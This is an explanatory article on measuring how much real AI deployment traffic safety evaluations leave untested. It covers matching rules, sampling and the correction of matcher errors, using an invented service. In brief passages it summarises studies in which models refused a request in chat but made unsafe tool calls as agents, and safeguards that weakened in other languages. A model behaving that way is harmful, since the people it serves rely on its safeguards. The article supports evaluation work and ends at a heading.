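# Measuring how much real deployment traffic safety evaluations left untested

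## What it means for traffic to be untested

A safety evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and judges whether the output is acceptable. Developers run thousands of these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results in a system card, the document that accompanies the release. After release, users send the system whatever they like, and some of their inputs resemble nothing the testers tried. Statisticians have methods for estimating how large a share of the traffic these inputs make up. The methods estimate slightly different quantities, and it is easy to report an estimate of one as if it were an estimate of another.

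Traffic means the inputs that a deployed system receives, counted in messages, conversations or whole agent tasks. Testers have to choose the unit in advance, because a share of messages can differ substantially from a share of conversations when a few users write at great length. They also have to specify whose traffic they are measuring. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) replays old ChatGPT conversations with new models. It excludes Temporary Chats, employees, enterprise customers, API and coding-agent use, and every conversation with a file attached, so its rates describe only the remaining traffic.

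The amount of untested traffic matters largely because people use test results to support safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If the tests resemble only a small part of that use, someone has to argue on other grounds that the rest is safe. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists both the coverage of evaluations and the link from test results to real-world behavior as unresolved problems.

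### How a suite comes to differ from traffic

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a test case as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a grader as the logic that scores the result. Anthropic uses "evaluation suite" for a collection of cases with a common goal. For example, a customer-support suite might test refunds, cancellations and escalations. A wider definition is more useful for measuring coverage, in which the suite includes every case used to test the system's safety, whichever team wrote it.

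People write some of those cases by hand, starting from an idea of what might go wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes harmful single-message requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. For longer exchanges, policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. One new set, on covert influence campaigns, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. The card groups this material by policy area and language but doesn't report how much traffic falls into each group. Developers can also automate more of the writing. For GPT-Live-1, a voice model, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, partly to include situations too rare to sample easily.

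Adversarial cases are attempts to make the system fail. To create the fixed set of attacks in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instructed attacker models to get past the trained refusals of earlier GPT models. The earlier models scored lower on these prompts, as one would expect, and OpenAI warns that their scores do not represent performance on real traffic.

Log-derived cases begin as real conversations, but they usually don't occur in a suite in their natural proportions. Anthropic advises teams with a live product to look for cases in the bug tracker and the support queue, which is sensible but selects for failures. OpenAI built the production-based tests in the Astra card around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling ideally. The phrasing in such cases is authentic, but the cases were chosen because they were hard. Random selection preserves the natural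 proportions, and some developers now report results from both kinds of selection. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave scores on difficult prompts and, separately, estimated rates of disallowed content on a production-like distribution of user traffic.

There is good reason to test on a mix that differs from real traffic, because a suite that copied traffic exactly would spend most of its cases on harmless requests. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a tension between matching the messy phrasing and unclear intent of actual users and including enough high-risk prompts for statistically meaningful findings. It combines real, expert-written and synthetic prompts, and aims to keep 65% of the set unchanged between evaluation cycles so that scores stay comparable. That unchanged portion cannot reflect changes in what people ask.

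Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public archive of chatbot conversations. On a numerical measure of textual similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 or 0.19 against one another, depending on how Kaur represented the text, and about 0.06 against the real queries. The archive consists of ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble real attacks, as their designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

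The gap also appears in non-adversarial traffic. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) finds that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and fact-lookup, while real users want broader knowledge that they can apply. These comparisons show that test questions differ from real traffic, but they don't measure the share of traffic that the tests miss, which requires a definition of untested traffic.

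### A share of traffic, not of topics

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to one. For traffic, the outcomes can be kinds of input, where a kind is a group of inputs treated as alike for testing. A matching rule is a fixed procedure for deciding whether an input is of the same kind as an evaluated case. We assume for now that a good matching rule exists, although writing one is hard.

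The untested share is the probability that a random input from traffic matches no case in the evaluation suite. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of kind *k* in traffic, then

untested share = sum of *p*(*k*) over all kinds *k* that have no case in the suite.

Each kind of traffic counts in proportion to how often users send it. The number of topics on the testers' list and the number of cases per topic are not part of the formula.

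Suppose a shop's chatbot receives three kinds of conversation: delivery questions (90% of traffic), refund requests (9%), and threats of violence (1%). The testers worry about refunds and threats, so they write test cases only for those. Their tests cover two of the three kinds but only 10% of traffic. Another thousand refund cases would still leave 90% of traffic untested.

| Kinds with test cases | Kinds covered | Traffic covered | Untested share |
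|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and threats | 2 of 3 | 10% | 90% |
| Deliveries and refunds | 2 of 3 | 99% | 1% |
| Deliveries only | 1 of 3 | 90% | 10% |

Two of these suites cover the same number of kinds, but their untested shares are 90% and 1%. The suite with the 1% share leaves out the threats. A low untested share means that most use resembles something in the suite, but the suite can still omit the conversations where a mistake would do the most damage.

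Something close to the shop example happens in real systems. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compares synthetic and authentic questions for a system that looks up documents before it answers. The synthetic questions covered more topics because they spread across the whole collection, while the authentic ones clustered on a few pages about class schedules, exam deadlines and forms. Returning the five most requested pages for every question would have included the right page for 54.5% of authentic questions, against 23.3% of synthetic ones. Nearly half of the authentic questions collected before deployment needed either live data or an explicit refusal, and standard synthetic benchmarks test neither.

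### An invented service, and what a sample of it can show

The larger example used from here on is an invented general-purpose chat assistant that handles 50 million conversations a month. Its developer has an evaluation suite of 8,000 cases, some hand-written, some adversarial and some derived from logs, and a traffic sample of 10,000 conversations drawn uniformly at random from a month's logs. The unit is the conversation throughout.

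If each of the 8,000 cases stood for one conversation, the suite would cover 0.016% of the month. A useful measure of coverage therefore has to let one case stand for many conversations, and the definition of a kind determines which ones.

A random sample is chosen by chance, and in a uniform one every conversation has the same probability of being picked. The sample here contains 10,000 of 50 million conversations, or one in 5,000. The precision of an estimated proportion depends mainly on the sample size and hardly at all on the total number of conversations. Statisticians express this precision with a confidence interval, a range computed by a procedure that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. With 10,000 conversations, a 95% interval for any proportion extends at most about one percentage point to either side of the estimate.

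The sample is likely to miss rare kinds of conversation. In the invented service, a kind that makes up one conversation in a million occurs about 50 times a month, but the sample has only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) used this design. It randomly sampled 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, from users who had agreed to share data for research. Separately, clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations, whether or not the software had flagged them, to bound how often the whole detection process misses a user at risk. The study uses the "rule of three" for this bound: if *n* random draws contain no event, the event's rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 600 conversations, that is 0.5%. The bound applies only to the population sampled, and users who decline to share their data may talk about different things.

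### Three questions that sound alike

Someone who asks how much of the service's traffic is untested could mean any of three things, and each calls for its own method.

The untested share is the fraction of traffic that matches no case in a fixed suite. To estimate it, the developer applies the matching rule to each of the 10,000 sampled conversations, calculates the fraction that match none of the 8,000 cases, and puts a confidence interval around it. The suite doesn't need to be balanced, because the randomness comes from the traffic sample.

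The missing mass is the total probability of the kinds of traffic that are absent from a random sample of traffic, and one minus the missing mass is the sample coverage. Nobody can count the missing mass directly from the sample, because the sample contains none of those kinds. Good–Turing estimators instead infer it from the singletons, the kinds that appear exactly once. This inference requires random draws. If half the cases in a hand-written suite are one of a kind, that reflects the writers' preference for variety and provides no information about what users send. The missing mass is relevant to testing when developers build their test cases from a random sample of traffic.

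For the shop's chatbot, the missing mass and the untested share can be very different. A random sample of 50 conversations will almost certainly include deliveries and refunds, but there is a 60% chance that it includes no threats. If only threats are missing from the sample, the missing mass is 1%. The untested share is still 90%, because the suite covers only refunds and threats. A developer who reported the missing mass as the untested share would understate it by a factor of 90.

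The failure rate is the probability that the system behaves unsafely on a random input from traffic. Matching inputs or counting their kinds can't measure this rate, because neither involves looking at responses. Evaluators can estimate it by judging the system's behavior on a random sample of traffic, either in the logs or by replay, which means giving a new model the opening of a logged conversation and judging its new response.

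A clean run on the test suite does not show that untested traffic is safe. Zero harmful outputs in 520 independent prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, but only for the distribution that supplied those prompts. Kaur points out that without an assumption linking the tests to deployment, the result puts no upper limit on the rate in deployment. The harm could be confined to inputs that testers almost never try but users send nearly all the time.

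Generalizing from the suite to similar questions would not help with untested traffic either, because that traffic has no counterpart in the suite. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of questions like them. The second estimate has a wider confidence interval because it allows for the choice of questions, but it still covers only questions like those in the benchmark.

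Failures can also occur in tested traffic. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) scored real health conversations twice, first with a fixed rubric and then taking into account what the user had disclosed earlier. One in four of the conversations that the rubric had cleared were rated high-risk the second time. Some of the largest corrections were in fitness coaching, which seems like one of the safest topics. A suite with plenty of fitness cases could match every one of those conversations and still miss the danger in them. Conversely, untested traffic may be entirely harmless. If 10% of traffic is untested, there could be failures in none of those conversations or in all of them.

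## Deciding which inputs count as alike

The size of the untested share depends on the matching rule, and no rule is neutral. A developer can apply two rules correctly to the same logs and get very different numbers. If a rule treats all health questions as one kind, nearly every health question in traffic will have a tested counterpart, but far fewer will if the rule separates them by medicine, language and connected tools.

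### Messages, conversations and agent runs

The developer first has to decide what the rule compares. Single messages are the easiest to compare, but they can leave out what makes a request dangerous, such as something the user revealed earlier in the conversation.

Whole conversations keep that context, but one conversation may contain several requests. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe and then for the safe dose of a painkiller, and the suite covers only recipes. The conversation counts as tested if one matching request is enough, but not if every request needs a match. In the invented service, a conversation's kind is that of its riskiest request, so this one is a dosage question.

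An agent is a model that can act through tools, for example by sending files or making payments. The natural unit for an agent is the whole run, which includes the request, the available tools, the agent's permissions and the data the tools return. These details greatly affect safety. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used matched versions of harmful requests, some for plain chat and some for a model with tools such as wire transfers or patient records. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version.

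The tool versions also named the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) keeps the request and the model the same and still finds that safety is substantially worse with agent inputs than with chatbot inputs. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusals appears as soon as the model has access to a tool, before anyone instructs it to act. A matching rule for agents should therefore record which tools were available, even if the model never used them.

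### Labels, clusters and distances

A matching rule can be a partition, which puts every input into exactly one kind. An input counts as tested if the suite has a case of its kind. People can define the kinds as labels, such as task types. *Trace2Eval* (2026) assigns task types to real sessions with coding agents and to the tasks in SWE-bench, a family of software-engineering benchmarks. All the labeled SWE-bench tasks are programming tasks, which make up 53.1% of the labeled coding traffic. If the kinds are task types, a suite built from these benchmarks would leave the other 46.9% untested. Debugging accounts for 62.2% of SWE-bench and only 14.2% of the traffic, but this imbalance doesn't affect the untested share.

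Software can also form the kinds by clustering, which groups texts by similarity without labels chosen in advance. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026) applies this to NFCorpus, a test set for document search, and finds that its queries touch only 50.9% of the clusters, even though a query touches a cluster by mentioning any one of the entities in it. Because this percentage counts each cluster equally, the 182 clusters with no query could account for a lot of traffic or hardly any.

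The other form of matching rule is a distance threshold. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer picks a distance *r* and counts an input as tested if at least one case in the suite lies within *r* of it. Then

untested share = probability that the distance from a random input to its nearest case is greater than *r*.

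This formula does not divide inputs into separate kinds, because two inputs can each be within distance *r* of a third without being within *r* of each other. For example, if *r* is 1 and three inputs lie on a line at 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the middle input is close enough to both of the others, but they are too far apart. The developer could form groups by merging all inputs that such links connect, but a long chain can then put two unrelated requests into one group. The lack of separate kinds is an obstacle to Good–Turing estimates of the missing mass, which count kinds that appear once, although a distance-based version of the missing mass exists. A comparison with a fixed suite is still possible because it only requires finding the nearest case.

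The share of traffic counted as untested depends on how similar an input must be to a test case to count as tested. A strict threshold raises that share because fewer inputs have a close enough case, while a loose one lets in false matches. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) studies semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new query resembles an old one. With a loose threshold, the cache gave a wrong answer to between 11% and 34% of requests on the paper's benchmarks, although a human check suggested that noisy labels inflate these rates. If the earlier queries had been test cases, a developer would have wrongly counted those requests as tested.

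No similarity threshold classifies every pair of inputs correctly. Xin and Abouelseoud give the example of a user who wants to pause a subscription and another who wants to cancel one. The two questions have very similar wording but need different answers, while two differently worded questions about dogs and honey can have the same answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) states that, in general, if a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, any threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one. Such pairs are common in practice.

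A developer can improve on raw similarity by training a model on pairs that people have marked as alike or different. Xin and Abouelseoud did something close to this with labeled pairs of queries. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right match scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.88 on single chat queries and from 0.60 to 0.71 on single search queries. For conversations with several turns, they cite work by Atalar and colleagues in which embedding distance reached an AUC of only 0.62 to 0.74.

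### Three answers from one sample

The invented service shows how much the fineness of a partition matters. Its developer sorts the same 10,000 conversations and 8,000 cases at three levels of detail.

| What defines a kind | Number of kinds | Average cases per kind | Conversations with no match | Untested share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad topic | 60 | 133 | 100 | 1% |
| Topic and type of request | 2,000 | 4 | 1,200 | 12% |
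| Topic, request, language and tool state | 40,000 | 0.2 | 5,500 | 55% |

A user might ask in Swahili, with web search switched on, how much of a painkiller is safe to take. The suite's dosage questions are all in English and without tools. The conversation matches any health case at the coarsest level, the dosage cases at the middle level, and nothing at the finest level.

Each level splits the kinds in the level above, so the untested share can only rise or stay the same as the detail increases. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports the same effect in data from wearable sensors, where going from 14 to 44 to 78 states increased the share of the data in states with too few examples. At the finest level in the table, 8,000 cases can cover at most a fifth of the 40,000 kinds, but the kinds they cover account for 45% of traffic because they include many of the most common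 ones.

The choice of level changes these estimates by 54 percentage points, while their sampling error is at most about one point either way. Collecting more conversations would reduce the sampling error but not the 54-point difference.

Changing how similar two conversations must be to count as alike can produce almost any result. If all conversations count as alike, a single test case brings the untested share to zero. If only identical conversations match, nearly everything is untested. The developer therefore needs a reason for the chosen level of similarity that doesn't depend on the number it produces.

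### When a test result carries over

Evaluators group inputs so that a test on one can stand in for tests on the rest. A good matching rule therefore groups inputs so that the result for one predicts the results for the others. Groups that are too broad don't allow this, because a safe answer about vitamins, for example, is weak evidence that a model will answer safely about overdoses. Very narrow groups usually do, but each result then applies to very little traffic. The best rule makes groups as broad as possible while still letting one result predict the others.

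Developers can check this by holding out some cases from each kind and comparing their failure rates with those of the rest. The held-out cases should differ from the others in some respect that the rule ignores, because a purely random split would give both parts the same expected failure rate however mixed the kind is. At the middle level in the example, the developer could test the English cases of a kind and hold out the Swahili ones, or test the conversations without tools and hold out those with web search.

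A comparison like this needs many cases when failures are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 280 cases in each group, but the suite averages four per kind. The developer could write more cases for a few important kinds, or pool the comparison across many kinds.

One way to pool results across kinds is to compare pairs. Suppose the developer picks 1,000 kinds at random from those with test cases and takes one suite case and one logged conversation from each. The model fails 50 of the suite cases. On replay, it fails the logged conversation in 30 of those 50 kinds and in 20 of the other 950. The failure rate on logged conversations is 5% overall, 60% in kinds where the suite case failed, and 2.1% in kinds where it passed. These invented results would show that the grouping helps predict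 failures, but that a pass leaves some risk. If the rate were 5% in both groups, the grouping would be useless for prediction.

Models also vary from one attempt to the next, so a single pass and a single failure may be due to chance alone. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, therefore ran every prompt ten times in each setting. They also made the hold-out check more demanding by removing an entire language from the data and predicting the safety of responses in it. Their statistical model separates how robust an AI model is, how hard a prompt is, and how much harder a language makes prompts in general or that prompt in particular. Its AUC was 0.940 in the standard test and 0.875 with a whole language held out, where simple predictions from failure rates failed. Results from other languages can therefore help predict safety in a new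 one, but not if the developer just copies the failure rate across.

### How far phrasing and language matter

Recent experiments give some idea of which differences a rule can safely ignore. Most use models that are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their exact size.

In *Same Intent, Different Actions*, Kim (2026) wrote 52 harmful requests in six Korean phrasings, including neutral, polite, urgent and appealing to authority. Three Qwen3 models gave no unsafe replies in plain chat, whatever the phrasing. With tools, the largest model broke a safety rule in 5.1% of runs with the neutral phrasing and 15.4% with the urgent one. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models also received a label naming the phrasing of each harmful request, and the differences for urgency were not statistically significant in follow-up tests with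 closer controls.

Kim's count of affected tasks is more relevant to matching. In the follow-up tests, the largest model used tools unsafely in 12 of the 52 tasks with one phrasing, and testing three other phrasings revealed nine more. Some of those nine may have appeared because the model had more attempts, since each phrasing added three runs per task. Even so, a developer who tested only the first phrasing would have recorded passes on nine requests that the model could still fail.

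Small changes in wording can also determine whether a model refuses a harmless request. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built about 10,000 prompts from harmless originals and their paraphrases, and looked for refused prompts with close neighbors that the model accepted. They scored how sharply each refusal conflicted with its neighbors, using the model's internal signals as well as the wording. About half of the refusals by two Llama 2 models counted as severe conflicts, compared with almost none for Qwen3 8B. Whether paraphrases belong to the same kind may therefore depend on the model, so a grouping rule that worked for the last release needs another check for the next one.

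The evidence on language seems contradictory. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts but 35 in 375 attempts across five other languages, although a machine did both the translation and the labeling. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and that the gap depended on the type of harm. In Zhang and colleagues' data, however, 22 of 61 model configurations failed most often in English.

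Averages also look fairly stable in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which scores models from 0 to 1 on their handling of harmful requests. Adding Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese prompts to the English ones lowered the worst-affected model's score by 0.12, and three models scored slightly higher. But in *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found that responses to the same prompt received the same safety label in all 12 South Asian languages only 12.8% of the time.

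These findings are compatible, because an average can stay the same while different prompts fail in each language. The 12.8% agreement rate is also less alarming than it seems, because some disagreements are only between a safe answer and a refusal, and agreement across all 12 languages is a strict requirement. If each translation independently had an 84% chance of getting the prompt's usual label, all 12 would agree only about 12% of the time. Even then, the labels would vary too much for one English test to show whether a prompt is handled safely in every language.

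For the invented service, this evidence counts against using the middle level wherever tools are connected, and against ignoring language for at least some requests. Splitting every kind by both tools and language would produce the 40,000 kinds of the finest level, far more than the suite can cover. It would be better to split only the kinds that fail the hold-out check. Zhang and colleagues found that prompts with unusually large language gaps clustered in categories of physical harm such as theft and weapons, so those categories would be a good place to start.

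### Cells for a classifier

For some systems, the data themselves suggest how fine the kinds should be. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate how often a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, will be wrong in use. They divide the input space into small regions called cells. If *p*(*i*) is the probability that a random input falls in cell *i*, and *f*(*i*) is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong, then

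overall error probability = sum of *p*(*i*) × *f*(*i*) over all cells.

Dong and colleagues choose the size of the cells using class separation, the observation that inputs with different correct labels tend to be some minimum distance apart. In their running example, each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1. The closest two collected points with different labels are 0.004013 apart, where distance means the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. They therefore use a 250 by 250 grid of cells with sides of 0.004, so that no cell can contain two collected points with different labels.

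The correct label for a cell then comes from the data points inside it. Many cells are empty, and for these Dong and colleagues take a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions, assuming it does better than random guessing. If new data reveal two different labels in one cell, they assume the worst and set its error probability to 1. For the other cells, they draw random points and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They sample because class separation only ensures that the points in a cell have the same correct label, and the classifier may still get some of them wrong.

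The method also assumes that the data represent real use and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. It becomes harder to apply as inputs gain dimensions, because the number of cells grows exponentially. At 250 divisions per dimension, three dimensions give more than 15 million cells. Dong and colleagues compress each image from an underwater robot to eight numbers to estimate which inputs are common, and then test only a random selection of small regions.

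Open-ended text has no comparable scale. A conversation rarely has one correct label, and the distance between two texts is a poor guide to whether they call for the same response. Changing "pause" to "cancel" barely alters the text but changes what the user needs, which may stay the same even when the whole message is reworded. Two conversations can also have identical text but different tools connected, and an embedding of the text alone would put them at distance zero.

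A developer could try to copy the method by finding the smallest distance between an input the model handles safely and one it doesn't, but that distance would probably be close to zero. Anonto and colleagues found pairs of accepted and refused prompts with similarity scores above 0.9, and their measure of conflict still varied widely among these near-duplicates. Cells small enough to separate all such pairs would each hold little more than one conversation, so almost all traffic would be untested.

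A developer can match inputs by their effect on the model's behavior instead of by distance. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) breaks prompts into units and keeps only those that repeatedly and significantly change what the model does. A matching rule built on this idea would ignore differences that have no effect on the model. But the developer would have to rebuild the rule for each new model, so the untested shares of two models would no longer be comparable.

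### Fixing the rule in advance

The same sample can support estimates of 1%, 12% or 55%, so a developer who picks the rule for grouping inputs after seeing the results can also choose the estimate. This can happen without any dishonesty, because when a number looks too high, it's natural to look for kinds of input that could reasonably be merged, and there will always be some.

The remedy is to write the rule down first. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes a core test set that evaluators lock before each run and do not change in response to how models perform. Developers should lock the matching rule in the same way. It should specify the unit, the definition of each label, and how to handle conversations with several requests. A distance rule should also name the embedding model and the threshold, since the same threshold can be much stricter or looser in another embedding. The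 hold-out check requires looking at failures, so the developer should run it on an earlier model or on separate data, and fix the rule before counting anything in the main sample.

Reporting results at several levels of strictness lets readers see how much the results depend on the rule for matching inputs. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) uses a similarity threshold of 0.55 for its main results and also reports results for thresholds from 0.45 to 0.70. Scores generally fall as the threshold gets stricter, and the ranking of the methods changes, so the paper doesn't claim that one method is best at every threshold.

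The invented developer names the middle level as its main one in advance, because it is the finest level at which the suite still averages several cases per kind. All later sections use this level's 2,000 kinds and its untested share of 12%. The developer also publishes the untested shares for the coarser level (1%) and the finer level (55%). It states that, at the middle level, a question in Swahili with web search counts as tested if the suite contains the same type of question in English without web search.

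## Counting untested traffic against a fixed suite

Once the matching rule is fixed, counting the sampled conversations that match nothing in the suite gives an estimate of the untested share. In the invented service, 1,200 of the 10,000 match nothing, so the estimate is 12.0%.

The interval around it comes from the standard formula for a proportion. If *u* is the estimate and *n* the number of conversations drawn, then

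95% interval = *u* ± 1.96 × √(*u*(1 − *u*)/*n*) = 12.0% ± 0.64 percentage points,

or roughly 11.4% to 12.6%. Over a month, that is between 5.7 and 6.3 million conversations.

The formula works for any fixed suite, however the developer put it together. But the count is wrong if the developer writes test cases from the sampled conversations, because those conversations then match their own cases. Some of the 8,000 cases come from logs, so the developer should draw the traffic sample separately, once the suite is final.

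The 12% also includes kinds of conversation that nobody has thought of, provided the rule allows "none" as a result. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of ChatGPT use in the United States, uses a language model to assign each conversation one of 28 subjects, with a separate category for those that are unclear or not on the list. Without such a category, the software has to put every strange conversation into the nearest familiar kind. If 200 of the 1,200 unmatched conversations fit no listed kind and the software assigned them all to tested kinds, the estimate would drop to 10%.

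The developer can't calculate the untested share of traffic from the suite alone. Good–Turing estimators divide the number of singletons by the sample size, and someone could do the same with test cases. If 400 of the 8,000 cases were the only ones of their kind, the result would be 5%. If the test writers then added a paraphrase of each of those 400, no singletons would remain and the result would fall to zero. But the paraphrases would cover no new kinds, so 12% of traffic would still be untested.

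### Drawing the sample

A uniform sample has to give each unit being measured, whether a message or a conversation, the same chance of selection. Williams and colleagues sample individual user messages, which suits their method because they regenerate one response at a time. A developer who sampled messages to measure a share of conversations would overrepresent long conversations. If a tenth of conversations had 20 user messages and the rest had two, the long conversations would supply 53% of the sampled messages.

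Traffic also varies with the time of day and year. In the Rutgers data, health is the main subject of about one conversation in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning, compared with one in ten overall, and questions about schoolwork fall by half over the winter break. The draws should therefore cover the whole month, though they still describe only that month. The mix also changes over longer periods. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice has overtaken writing as the most common type of request, at 28.1%. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They tentatively suggest that the most recent traffic is the best guide to the next release.

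Uniform draws provide little information about small groups. If an automatic filter marks 1% of the invented service's conversations as possibly dangerous, the sample will contain only about 100 of them, and the untested share within that group will be uncertain by up to ten points either way. The developer can instead use a stratified sample, which draws from each group separately and then weights the results by the groups' true sizes:

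untested share = sum of (group's share of traffic) × (untested share within the group).

For example, the developer might draw 2,000 marked conversations and 8,000 others, and find that 600 of the marked ones and 945 of the others match nothing in the suite. The untested share is then 30% in the marked group and 11.8% in the rest. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives an overall estimate of 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 11.8% = 12.0%. The margin of error for the marked group is now about two points, and the overall margin grows only from 0.64 to 0.70 points. Dividing all 1,545 unmatched conversations by 10,000, without weighting, would overstate the untested share at 15.5%.

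Privacy rules limit use of the sample. For *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot, software processed the conversations in a setting where no one could read them, and every published aggregate covered at least five users from five customer organizations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which analyzes Bing Copilot conversations, reports only aggregates over more than 200 users.

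Minimum group sizes hardly affect the untested share, which is a single total over the whole sample, but they can hide entries in the list of untested kinds that the developer needs to write new cases. If the 1,200 unmatched conversations belonged to 400 kinds, a 200-user minimum would hide nearly all of those kinds. A ban on reading conversations prevents anyone from checking whether the software matched them correctly.

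### Traffic outside the sample

Even a perfectly random sample represents only the traffic the developer can draw from. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), for example, covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers the same plans and notes that leaving out enterprise products, education products and the coding agent Codex understates use at work and in education.

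The developer can calculate how much excluding some traffic could change the untested share. Suppose the invented company also sells its assistant to businesses under contracts that forbid it to analyze their conversations. The 50 million chat conversations are 80% of its traffic, and the business conversations are the other 20%. The chat conversations add 0.8 × 12% = 9.6 percentage points to the overall untested share. The business conversations add nothing if the suite covers all of them and 20 points if it covers none. The overall share could therefore be anywhere from 9.6% to 29.6%, before allowing for sampling error.

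Sampling more chat conversations would not narrow this range, but a small sample from the business channel would. If the contracts allowed a random draw of 500 business conversations and 150 of them matched nothing in the suite, the overall estimate would be 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 30% = 15.6%, plus or minus about one percentage point. If no such draw is possible, the developer can report the range or limit the claim to the chat assistant, where the 12% estimate still applies.

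### Correcting for a matcher that makes mistakes

People can't compare 10,000 conversations with 8,000 cases by hand, so software has to apply the matching rule, and it will sometimes get it wrong. To find out how often, the developer asks careful reviewers to apply the written rule to some of the conversations and treats their answers as the truth. In the invented service, the software flags 90% of the truly untested conversations as untested, and wrongly flags 4% of the tested ones. If *u* is the true untested share, the share that the software flags is

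0.12 = 0.90 × *u* + 0.04 × (1 − *u*),

and solving for *u* gives

*u* = (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.90 − 0.04) = 9.3%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers, and it works in the same way for a matcher. In whole conversations, the result looks like this:

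| | Flagged as untested | Counted as tested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly untested | 837 | 93 | 930 |
| Truly tested | 363 | 8,707 | 9,070 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

The software mislabels a larger fraction of untested conversations than of tested ones, but there are so many more tested ones that false flags outnumber misses by almost four to one. Lee and colleagues derive the true share of untested conversations at which the two errors cancel, here 0.04/(0.04 + 0.10), or about 29%. The raw count is too high when the true share is below that and too low when it is above.

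The error rates are also estimates, and their uncertainty can matter more than the sampling error. If the developer measured them on 200 tested and 200 untested conversations, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about three points around the 9.3%, compared with 0.64 points for the raw count. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the 4% error rate on tested conversations, so the developer should have reviewers spend most of their time on those. With 2,000 tested and 200 untested conversations, the margin falls to about 1.2 points.

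However, to find 200 untested conversations by random selection, the reviewers would have to label about 2,200 conversations. The share of those 2,200 that are untested is already an estimate of the overall untested share, also with a margin of about 1.2 points, and it doesn't require the software. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes PPI++, a method that combines the two sources. It adjusts the reviewers' estimate according to whether the software flags a larger share of the full sample than of the labeled part. In this example, the margin would be about 0.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the developer can measure the error rates once and reuse them every month, which is only valid if the software keeps making errors at the same rates on new traffic.

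The correction also becomes unstable when the software can barely distinguish tested from untested conversations, because it divides by the difference between the two flagging rates (0.86 in the example). With rates of 60% and 30%, any error in the raw count would more than triple. The correction gives a negative result when the software flags a smaller share of conversations than its false-flag rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports an extreme case from a system that handled transactions, where the automated check flagged nothing in one data set, and no correction can recover the true rate from a count of zero.

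Developers must also measure the matcher's errors per conversation, because they are counting conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tests a classifier that decides whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so it falsely matched about 3% of dissimilar pairs. A matcher has to compare each conversation with many cases. At that error rate, an untested conversation compared with its 20 nearest cases would have nearly a 50% chance of at least one false match, if the errors were independent. The reviewers therefore need to judge the matcher's final answer for the whole conversation.

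From here on, the invented service has a matcher that makes no errors, so its untested share stays at 12%.

### What outsiders can sample

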